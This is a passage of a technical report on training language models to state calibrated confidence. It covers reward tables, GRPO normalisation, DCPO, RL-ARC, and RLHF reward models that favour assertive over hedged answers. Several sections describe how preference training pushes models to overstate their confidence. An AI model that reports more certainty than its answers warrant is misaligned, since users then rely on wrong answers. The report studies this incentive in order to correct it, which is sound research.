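|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
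| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The two Qwen models had the best AUROC and the worst calibration. Rounding to 11 numbers can't explain the poor calibration. A model that always chose the number with the highest expected reward would be off by at most about 8 points, which happens when it says "9" for an answer with a 97.8% chance of being right. Gemma and both Qwen models have average errors above this limit. These three models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, but training did not bring them to the reward's maximum.

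The method also helped on a set of questions that had several answers, each with its own number. ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.69.

### Scoring every word at once

Once a grader has marked an answer, the reward for every possible confidence word is known, so there is no need to sample one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, make use of this. Their method reads off the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each permitted number i, from 0 to N, and computes the loss

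q₀(y − 0)² + q₁(y − 1/N)² + … + q_N(y − 1)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the average Brier score over all the numbers the model might have stated. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + Σ qᵢ(i/N − p)²

Each qᵢ appears once, multiplied by a constant, so the loss is linear in the probabilities. Moving some probability from one number to another with a smaller constant always lowers the loss, however the rest is distributed. The minimum therefore puts all the probability on the number closest to p. (If p is exactly halfway between two numbers, they tie.)

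The loss would not have this property if the designer averaged the stated numbers first and then took the squared error of that average. With p = 0.7, a model could reach the minimum by saying "100%" seven times out of ten and "0%" the other three, because the average would be correct even though every individual report would be badly wrong.

To use the method with confidence words, a designer can replace the squared errors with rewards from any strictly proper table and maximize the sum. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and "highly likely" and "highly unlikely" begin with the same token. So the program has to either compute the probability of each whole expression or have the model output a one-token code that the interface displays as words.

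On average, both approaches push the model in the same direction. A model turns a numerical score for each word into a probability, and the average update to word k's score is proportional to

qₖ × (expected reward of word k − average expected reward of the model's current words)

Computing the loss over all the confidence words removes the randomness from which word the model chooses, but the loss still depends on whether the answer happens to be right.

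Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one response to each. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors, whereas each *Rewarding Doubt* run took seven days on one, though with different data. These are the results on HotpotQA:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
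| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 31.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 29.0% | 28.6% |

Qwen trained on the numbers 0 to 9, where "3" stands for 33%. Its ECE was worse than the roughly 0.05 it would have gotten by answering "3" every time. The short scale doesn't seem to be the cause, because Ministral used the same one, and Llama still reached an ECE of 0.061 when trained on it. All three models had a loss with the right minimum, but Qwen's training ended far from it.

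Li and colleagues' trained Llama model was also better calibrated when it gave its answer before its confidence, with an average ECE over five question sets of 0.108, compared with 0.177 in the reverse order. This may be partly because the model was trained to answer first, but the untrained model also did worse when it stated its confidence first.

### From percentages to words

Li and colleagues also tested whether models trained to give their confidence as numbers could give it in words. They asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, which the prompt defined as 66–100%, 33–66% and 0–33%. On HotpotQA, the trained Llama model's words had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.59 for the untrained model's words and 0.74 for the trained model's percentages. Over all five question sets, training raised the average AUROC of the words from 0.57 to 0.65 for Llama, from 0.55 to 0.63 for Qwen and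 from 0.52 to 0.66 for Ministral.

The models' ability to rank answers by reliability therefore carried over to words they hadn't trained on. But AUROC measures only how well the reports rank right answers above wrong ones. It would be the same if "high" answers were right 90% or 40% of the time. Li and colleagues left out calibration, saying that the words have no exact probabilities, although the ranges in their prompt would have allowed a basic check.

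In a further test that comes closer to measuring calibration, the researchers asked the trained Llama model to express uncertainty in its own words, and GPT-4o converted phrases like "I'm fairly certain" into percentages. The ECE on HotpotQA was 0.164, four times the 0.041 for explicit percentages. Some of that error may come from GPT-4o's conversions. Even so, a designer who wants calibrated words should probably train on those words, because the reward then sets each word's threshold directly.

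### Why thresholds stay blurred

Near a threshold, two words earn almost the same average reward, and chance can easily hide the difference. For example, if the threshold is 60% with a weight of 1, and the model gets a kind of question right 65% of the time, choosing the higher word gains 0.4 on a right answer and loses 0.6 on a wrong one. The average gain is 0.05, but the standard deviation for a single answer is √(0.65 × 0.35), or 0.48.

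For the average gain to be two standard errors above zero, the number of graded answers has to reach

n = 4p(1 − p) ÷ (p − t)²

which is about 360 here. The weight cancels out, so raising it doesn't help.

| Chance of being right | Average gain from the higher word | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.02 | 2,360 |
| 65% | 0.05 | 360 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 84 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 16 |

These figures assume that the program scores both words on the same answers, which it can do when the answer is fixed. If it instead scores one word on half the answers and the other word on the rest, chance differences in how many answers are correct no longer cancel out. Distinguishing "likely" from "about even" at 65% with the earlier five-word table would then take about 9,500 answers.

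The model doesn't need this many examples of every question, since it can apply what it learns to similar ones. Still, 2,000 training questions can correct overconfidence of 40 points far more easily than they can teach the model which of two words to use near a threshold. A designer should expect the model to shift gradually from one word to the next around each threshold. The mistakes that are hardest to train away also lose the least reward.

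### The pull of the starting model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which helps keep the text fluent. The usual penalty is a strength β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For the confidence word, training then maximizes

Σ qₖRₖ − β Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/sₖ)

where Rₖ is the expected reward of word k, and sₖ and qₖ are its probabilities before and after training. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, shows that qₖ is proportional to

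sₖ × e^(Rₖ/β)

The best policy is now a mixture of words. In the five-word table at p = 0.7, "likely" has an expected reward of 0.9 and "highly likely" has 0.8. Suppose the starting model uses only these two and uses "highly likely" three times as often as "likely". With β = 0.1, the odds of "highly likely" over "likely" fall to 3 × e^(−1), or 1.10 to 1, so the trained model still uses "highly likely" 52% of the time. More training wouldn't change this, because the mixture is the optimum.

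The penalty also lowers the threshold. The two words are equally common where the reward difference offsets the starting preference, which is β ln 3 ÷ w below the intended threshold. With a weight w of 1, that is 11 points, so "highly likely" becomes the more common word at 69% instead of 80%. Always showing the most probable word would stop the model from mixing the two words but leave the threshold at 69%.

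Only the size of the rewards relative to β matters. With β fixed, multiplying every reward by 4 cuts the share of "highly likely" at p = 0.7 from 52% to about 5%. A designer could also apply the penalty only to the answer, since confidence words from a fixed list can't become ungrammatical.

Damani and colleagues used no such penalty. Li and colleagues tried a related one, which trains the model to keep reproducing the original text. It lowered Llama's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.072 to 0.041, apparently because without it the model sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself. But it raised Ministral's ECE from 0.103 to 0.180. The penalty therefore helps only when the model's faulty output is a bigger problem than the habits it had before training.

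### How dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

GRPO compares several outputs for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates at a similar size across questions, but it can override the values in the reward table.

Suppose a group contains reports on one fixed answer, half using "likely" and half using "highly likely". The intended threshold is 80%, and the answer has a 70% chance of being right.

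| | If right | If wrong | Average at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for "likely" | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.90 |
| Reward for "highly likely" | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of the group | 0.1 | 0.4 | – |
| "Highly likely", minus the group average | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.05 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, training correctly makes "highly likely" less common. With it, the gain and the loss become equal, so training favors the more confident word whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. For any two words and any weights, the division cancels the numbers that set the threshold, so the threshold is always 50%.

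Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this problem in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* for models that predict uncertain events, where all forecasts in a group share one outcome. They show that it gets worse during training. When most forecasts are above 50%, rewards vary more if the event doesn't happen than if it does. Dividing by this larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, which makes forecasts more extreme and further increases the difference in spread.

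They first tested this with a minimal model that only had to learn the probability of "yes" in 20 categories of question. It could output any whole percentage from 1 to 99, and its reward was the logarithmic score. After training with standard GRPO, it output 99% for every category where the true probability of "yes" was above 50%, and 1% for every category where it was below. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict, from real laboratory data, whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells.

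| Training method | ECE, simulated questions | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When Bereket and Leskovec counted forecasts above 50% as "yes" and the rest as "no", all four methods were about equally accurate. A designer who tracked only accuracy would miss the bias. Bereket and Leskovec didn't train with the Brier score, but they calculated that it leads to the same bias.

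Leaving out the division fixes this. In a group of G answers, the average update is then (G − 1)/G times the correct update for the reward. This factor is close to 1 for large groups, and it doesn't affect the thresholds.

When a model writes a new answer for each output, a group can contain both right and wrong answers, so the argument applies less directly. But if a model gets a question right 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only right answers. Within such a group, rewards differ only because of the confidence words, and dividing by that small spread magnifies the push towards the most confident word. Dropping the division is safer here too, and Damani and colleagues did so.

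### Separate updates for answers and confidence

If one reward covers both the answer and the confidence word, every update affects both. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that when a model is overconfident, improving its answers conflicts with making its confidence honest. Right answers tend to carry higher confidence, so an update that makes them more common also raises average confidence, while correcting overconfidence requires lowering it.

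Their proof shows that the two updates conflict whenever confidence exceeds accuracy and is positively correlated with it. But the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target in the calibration update, even though better accuracy also narrows the gap between them. Let a be the accuracy on a question and c the average confidence, and take (c − a)² as the penalty. When the calibration update includes the effect of accuracy, the updates conflict only if the covariance between correctness and confidence is larger than the variance of correctness, which is a(1 − a). The covariance can't exceed a(1 − c), which is smaller than a(1 − a) whenever the model is overconfident. The conflict therefore disappears for this penalty, and the case for separate updates has to depend on experiments.

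Ma and colleagues developed DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), in which the model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence last. Updates to the reasoning and answer depend only on correctness, and updates to the confidence depend only on a confidence reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over five sets of competition problems.

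| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 60.4% | – |
| Correctness only, asked for confidence in the test | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| One combined reward, as in Damani and colleagues | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for separation, because removing it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE. The comparison with the combined reward is less clear, because simply asking the model trained on correctness for its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3 points. The combined reward may therefore not have caused the whole shortfall.

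DCPO's confidence reward is not proper, however. It is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is the average of the answer's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in its group. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are right, the target is about 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average absolute error is smallest at the more common target, so the model maximizes its reward by reporting 85%. The best report is above 75% for any question the model gets right more than half the time, and below 25% for any it gets right less than half the time.

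Squared error would make 70% the best report in this example, but the blended target would still distort the model's reports when it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, on a question the model gets right half the time, the average target is only 70%. Using only the answer's own correctness avoids this. But in Ma and colleagues' tests with absolute error, dropping the group average raised the ECE from 0.128 to 0.138 and lowered accuracy by 2 points. A designer can keep the separate updates and replace the confidence reward with a strictly proper table.

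### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore have the model state two numbers: its confidence c in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning. They start from a correctness reward minus the Brier penalty on c, and then subtract

- 0.4(c − r)² if the answer is right
- 0.15r² if the answer is wrong

The training never checks the reasoning itself, so the best r depends only on the answer's chance of being right. A model that fully maximized this reward would therefore use r to repeat information already in c. The reward also slightly favors understating confidence in the answer. At p = 0.7, the best values are c = 0.67 and r = 0.58.

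The table compares RL-ARC with the reward used by Damani and colleagues. Lee and Lee trained all the models on mathematics, and the "other subjects" are six sets of reasoning and factual questions.

| Model and reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Damani and colleagues | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
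| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, Damani and colleagues | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

The improvements are consistent but small, and it isn't clear that the reasoning score explains them. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE on other subjects was 0.15, slightly better than with both terms. With only the term for right answers, it was 0.21. But with only the penalty for wrong answers, the best r is always 0 and the best c is p, the same as under the plain Brier reward. Any benefit must come from how training proceeds, perhaps because a model that learns to write low numbers for its reasoning also becomes more cautious about its answers. The improvements could also be due to chance. Across the other settings Lee and Lee tried for the two terms, accuracy in mathematics ranged from 54.1%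 to 57.6%, a wider gap than the one between RL-ARC and the simpler reward.

For confidence words, a second report seems worth adding only if something grades the reasoning. Otherwise, users have to interpret another number that has no clear meaning of its own.

### Words the model never tries

Before training, the Llama model in *Rewarding Doubt* mostly gave scores of 8 or above. A model like this rarely produces lower confidence words, so training has little chance to reinforce them when they would earn a higher reward. If the model uses a word 1% of the time, the word appears in only 8% of groups of eight sampled answers. Scoring every word at once doesn't fully solve the problem, because each word's update is still proportional to its current probability. With two words, the update to the better one is about 25 times smaller when its probability is 1% than when it is 50%.

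The simplest remedy is to give the model practice using every confidence word on the list before reinforcement learning begins. For example, a designer could briefly fine-tune it on responses that use these words equally often, then use the reward to teach it when to use each one.

A model can also stop using some confidence words during training. Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward pushed a model's reports towards the two ends of the scale. Dividing by the standard deviation favors the ends, so it may have contributed if their version of the training kept that step. The absence of a middle word isn't a fault if few answers to the training questions fall in its range. A designer can check this by grouping similar questions and measuring whether the model's accuracy on any group falls in that range.

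### Missing and unreadable reports

Sometimes the model leaves out the confidence word or writes something the program can't read. The reward for such a response must be low enough that the model never gains by omitting the word. Bereket and Leskovec gave these responses the worst reward on the scale. Bani-Harouni and colleagues gave them −3, while the worst reward for a readable report was −1.

Models seem to learn the response format quickly. With a penalty of −1, the share of badly formatted responses in Ma and colleagues' training fell from 1.60% to 0.20% within 40 steps, and to 0.15% by step 120.

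The program that reads the words can also make mistakes. "Unlikely" and "highly unlikely" both contain "likely", so a program that searches for "likely" anywhere in the text would score them as expressions of confidence. Training would then teach the model the wrong meaning for those words. Requiring the word to appear on its own line, and matching the whole line against the list, prevents this.

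## Combining the reward with training on human preferences

So far, only the reward table has acted on the confidence word. Most chatbots also go through RLHF, in which people rate answers and tend to mark down those that express doubt. Developers want both kinds of training to succeed. According to the online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview counts calibration as part of honesty, alongside truthfulness and not deceiving users.

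### How people and reward models judge doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the preference datasets behind an open reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Annotators chose answers with hedges like "I'm not sure, maybe" 9% less often than plain answers, and 8% less often than answers with phrases like "I'm certain". They also chose plain answers 9% more often than the ones that expressed certainty, so their bias was against doubt rather than in favor of explicit certainty.

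The reward model had learned the same order. For replies to questions about capital cities, it gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to emphatic ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. If a model is supposed to attach a confidence word to every answer, these scores favor leaving the word out. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so leaving out the confidence word has about the same effect on reliance as expressing high confidence.

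Annotators also find it harder to notice mistakes in text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. Measured against the researchers' own careful checks, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative answers than in the cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't show that assertiveness causes higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive, but that explanation doesn't account as easily for the missed errors.

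Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how explicit confidence scores affect reward models' ratings. They added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of each answer and from 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model on a leading benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the researchers hedged the right answer instead, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

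### What early RLHF models could still report

Researchers first noticed RLHF's effect on calibration in the probabilities that models assign to their answers, not in the models' words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites work, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, suggesting that RLHF makes these probabilities less reliable. One reason, according to the paper, is that reinforcement learning pushes a model to put its probability on the most preferred answer instead of spreading it according to how often each answer is right.

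Tian and colleagues then tested whether the confidence RLHF models stated was more accurate than their probabilities. Since the researchers couldn't see the probabilities for several of the models, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed instead. They compared this with a percentage the model stated and with a word it chose from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They gave each word a number in two ways, using either Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of readers or the model's accuracy when it used that word on other questions. The table shows the ECE on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

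| Model | Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Agreement among samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| | Stated percentage | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| | Word, survey meaning | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| | Word, measured meaning | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | Agreement among samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| | Stated percentage | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
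| | Word, survey meaning | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| | Word, measured meaning | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Agreement among samples | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| | Stated percentage | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.386 |
| | Word, survey meaning | 0.179 | 0.071 | 0.376 |
| | Word, measured meaning | 0.077 | 0.019 | 0.047 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement among samples, although the advantage was less consistent for Llama on other measures. On SciQ, Claude 1 did worse with stated percentages than with agreement among samples. These results compare two measures of confidence in the same model, not models before and after RLHF, so they don't show whether RLHF harmed stated confidence.

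The last row for each model is the most useful for a designer because it shows that, on SciQ and TruthfulQA, most of the error disappears when the same words get new meanings based on the model's accuracy. No single published scale would achieve this, since the right meaning of a word differed between question sets, so a reward has to change how the model uses the words.

### What happens when the rewards are added

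Suppose the total reward is the reward table plus a preference score, multiplied by whatever scale the designer has chosen. Let d be the extra preference reward for moving up one word, regardless of whether the answer is right. If that step has threshold t and weight w, the expected gain from taking it is

w(p − t) + d

This is zero at

p = t − d/w

so the preference lowers the threshold by d/w. With w = 1, t = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the model does best by saying "highly likely" from 70%. The next table applies this to the five-word list with thresholds at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, when every step has a weight of 1 and the same d.

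| Word | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 0–20% | 0–10% | never | never |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 10–30% | 0–10% | never |
| About even | 40–60% | 30–50% | 10–30% | never |
| Likely | 60–80% | 50–70% | 30–50% | never |
| Highly likely | 80–100% | 70–100% | 50–100% | 0–100% |

The top word is always best once every threshold has fallen to zero. With equal steps and weights, that happens when d reaches w times the highest threshold, or 0.8 here. In practice, a smaller preference can be enough. If the model is right at least half the time on every kind of question in training, no other word has a higher expected reward once d reaches 0.3.

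The preference won't usually be equal at every step. Zhou and colleagues found a penalty for doubt, which would probably fall mostly between "about even" and "likely". If d is 0.3 at that step and zero elsewhere, the 60% threshold would move to 30%, below the 40% threshold where "about even" should begin. "About even" is then never the best word. Moving from "unlikely" straight to "likely" gains (p − 0.4) + (p − 0.6) + 0.3, which is positive when p is above 35%, so the model does best by calling an answer "likely" when it has a 36% chance of being right.

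Even a small term in the reward can matter. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) simulates raters' preference for confidence with a reward based on 11 confident words and phrases, such as "certainly" and "definitely". Using one of them adds about 0.09 to the reward, close to the 0.1 in the example. The list includes "sure", so this method would also reward "I'm not sure".

### Keeping the thresholds in place

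**Larger weights** reduce the shift but don't remove it, and they are practical only when d is small. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored emphatic replies 2.68 higher than hedged ones. If a designer added its scores unscaled, a step with that preference would need a weight of about 54 to stay within 5 points of its threshold. With that weight at every step, the top word's rewards for right and wrong answers would differ by 216, which would far outweigh the reward model's judgments of everything else in the response.

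**Subtracting the preference** works if the designer knows its size. To measure it, the designer can adapt the paired test by Leng and colleagues by putting each confidence word on the same set of answers, having the reward model score every version, and taking the average difference. But the average won't be right for every answer. Where it is 0.02 too small, a threshold with a weight of 1 is still 2 points too low.

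**Hiding the confidence word** from the reward model makes d exactly zero for a given answer, without the designer having to measure anything. A program deletes the line with the confidence word, the reward model scores the rest, and the word is scored using the table. This seems the best default, but the reward model can still reward the remaining text for sounding assured. A model could learn to write "This is definitely the 1947 treaty" and then add "about even" underneath, which could score well on both measures but give the reader two conflicting messages.

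**Correcting the reward model** is harder than it looks, because removing its bias towards confidence isn't the same as giving it the right thresholds. Suppose a corrected model adds c for a higher confidence word on a right answer and subtracts c on a wrong one. Its expected contribution is c(2p − 1), which is itself a bet with a threshold of 50% and a weight of 2c. Added to the table, it gives a threshold at the weighted average of the two:

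(wt + c) ÷ (w + 2c)

With w = 1, t = 0.8 and c = 0.1, this is 75%. The corrected reward model is better than the biased one, but it still pulls every threshold towards 50%.

**Training the confidence report separately** also makes d zero, as long as no preference reward affects the confidence word. A designer can finish preference training first, then hold the answers fixed and train only the word, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did in *Rewarding Doubt*. Both rewards can also be used in the same run if the preference reward updates only the answer and the table updates only the word. Either way, any penalty for departing from the starting model should apply only to the answer.

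| Remedy | Where an 80% threshold ends up |
|---|---|
| None (w = 1, d = 0.1) | 70% |
| Weight of 5 | 78% |
| Subtracting 0.08 instead of 0.1 | 78% |
| Corrected reward model (c = 0.1) | 75% |
| Hiding the word | 80% |
| Separate training, confidence last | 80% |
| Separate training, preferences last | the top word is always best |

### Reward models that take confidence into account

Leng and colleagues developed two corrections for cases where nobody has marked the answers right or wrong. Both use PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier.

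The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each training example contains an answer that people chose and one they rejected, both with a high and a low confidence score. The reward model learns to prefer the high score on the chosen answer and the low score on the rejected one. If people choose a certain kind of answer with probability c, the training loss is lowest when the reward for high confidence minus the reward for low confidence equals

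ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

This is positive when c is above 50% and negative when it is below. The only threshold is therefore a 50% chance that people would choose the answer, rather than a 50% chance that the answer is right. The training examples also contain no comparisons between scores such as 7 and 9, so they don't define what the intermediate scores should mean.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score, has the reward model rate the answer as r, and compares r with a running average A of recent ratings. The final reward for stating confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

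r + 2(r − A)(s − 0.5)

For a given answer, this reward is linear in s, so it is highest at s = 1 if the expected rating is above average and at s = 0 if the expected rating is below average. Like absolute error, it encourages the model to report only 0 or 1. Neither method is a proper scoring rule for correctness.

The table averages Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B over six question sets, with the model answering directly instead of reasoning first.

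| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.55 |
| RLHF without confidence scores | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.55 |
| RLHF with confidence scores, original reward model | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.54 |

Ordinary RLHF slightly lowered this model's ECE, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harmful to calibration. Accuracy had risen, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is too high. The harm is clearer in the third row, where the original reward model's input included the confidence scores. On the mathematics set GSM8K, that version got 10.46% of its answers right, with an ECE of 0.8954 and an AUROC of 0.50. These are exactly the values for a model that always states complete certainty, and the same is true of its results on a set of counting problems. The formula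 predicts this, because w is zero without a confidence reward, and any positive d then favors the top of the scale.

Both corrections lowered the ECE on all six question sets compared with the original reward model, and kept most of the benefit of RLHF. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, the model scored 7.34 before RLHF, 8.00 after ordinary RLHF, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. But the AUROC stayed close to its value before RLHF. The corrections seem to have made the model less overconfident without making its confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Where answer keys exist, a strictly proper table with the confidence word hidden from the reward model should do better.

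Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They feed it pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, and take the average difference between its internal activations for the two versions. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. For every new response they remove the part of the activation vector h that lies along it:

h − (p·h)p

The reward model then scores what is left. This reduced the bias in all five models without significantly lowering their accuracy on a general benchmark. Afterwards, each model tended to prefer the direct version of an answer when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when it had ranked them wrongly. This pattern is sensible but has the same limits as the corrected model in the formula above, because nothing sets the probability at which the preference should switch. The method may be more useful for the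 body of an answer, where hedges can appear anywhere and a program can't easily delete them.

### What later preference training can undo

If preference training comes last, the reward table no longer scores the confidence word. Training then pushes the model toward a more confident word whenever the reward model scores that word even slightly higher, and only the penalty for departing from the starting model limits this shift.

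The evidence on doing preference training after confidence training is indirect. Leng and colleagues compared public models before and after preference training on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The earlier versions used a wide range of confidence scores, and the later ones mostly used the top of the scale. Nobody had trained these models to state their confidence honestly, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that training's effect would remain after preference training.

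*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar change in how often models give each answer when sampled repeatedly. Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the original and the one with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the one trained with DPO, which uses preference pairs, was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes this to the loss, which is proper in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but not in DPO.

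A developer who has to run more preference training after calibrating the confidence words can include checkable questions in it, score them with the table, and keep hiding the confidence word from the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but giving both responses in each pair the same confidence word should remove most of the direct pressure on it. The developer should then measure calibration again on the final model, because preference training also changes the answers and therefore how likely each one is to be right.

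### Rewarding a reader's forecast

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) reward a whole paragraph according to how well a reader can answer questions after reading it. The paragraph can express confidence in any way that readers understand, whereas the earlier approaches in this report all score a word that a program can look up.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. The first teaches it to express confidence at all:

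1. A language model turns a trivia question into a broad request, such as "Write a paragraph about" its subject.
2. Llama writes many paragraphs in reply.
3. A stronger model combines them into one summary and adds confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. A claim in nine out of ten paragraphs might get "90%" or "I'm fairly sure".
4. Llama trains on these summaries.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Llama is given only the broad request and writes a paragraph. A simulated reader then gets the original trivia question and the paragraph. One small model lists the possible answers that the paragraph mentions, and another assigns each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

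The simulated reader's probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a paragraph that led the reader to assign a high probability to every possible answer would score well. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtract from the reward λ times the difference between the total and 1. Suppose the reader inflates all the true probabilities by a factor s. This adds ln s to the reward, while the penalty subtracts λ(s − 1). Near s = 1, the gain grows at a rate of 1 and the penalty at a rate of λ, so inflating the probabilities never raises the reward if λ is above 1.

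With that condition, the reward is strictly proper for the reader's forecast, meaning its average is highest when the reader ends up with the true probabilities. The reader, not the reward, determines what each word means. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the reader understands "likely" as 70% and "highly likely" as 90%, the model should switch to the stronger word at 81% under the logarithmic score. If the reader understands them as 80% and 95%, the model should switch at 89%. This dependence on the reader is an advantage if the simulated reader interprets words as users do, and a source of error if it doesn't.

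Band and colleagues compared their model, trained on readers' forecasts, with versions of Llama trained only to be factual. Their model had a much lower ECE, with similar or better accuracy, on trivia questions and on science questions it hadn't trained on. The trivia result held when people, rather than a simulated reader, made the forecasts. The model's ECE was comparable to that of several GPT-4 baselines, though GPT-4 was far more accurate.

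The model's biographies were also better calibrated, though it hadn't been trained on that task. They were more accurate partly because they made less precise claims, such as that the model was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". A reward based on specific questions should discourage vagueness about the facts those questions cover, but it can't discourage vagueness in the rest of the text.

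### Rewarding a listener's decision

Some users just decide whether to accept an answer, without forming a probability. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains for that decision. A Mistral-7B model gives ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of the model, the listener, sees each response with the answer removed, so it has to judge by how confident the response sounds. It accepts a response if its estimated probability of accepting is above 0.66, the median in the training data.

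The researchers then rank the four possible outcomes:

- The best outcomes are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong one that it rejects, which count equally.
- A right answer that it rejects comes next.
- A wrong answer that it accepts is worst.

They turn this ranking into about 14,000 preference pairs for DPO. The pairs include responses to the same question that differ in correctness, confidence or both.

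To find out what this ranking rewards, give the best outcomes a value of 1, the worst a value of 0, and a rejected right answer a value m in between. If the answer has probability p of being right, sounding confident enough for the listener to accept it has an expected value of p. Sounding unsure has an expected value of pm + (1 − p). Confidence is better when

p > 1 ÷ (2 − m)

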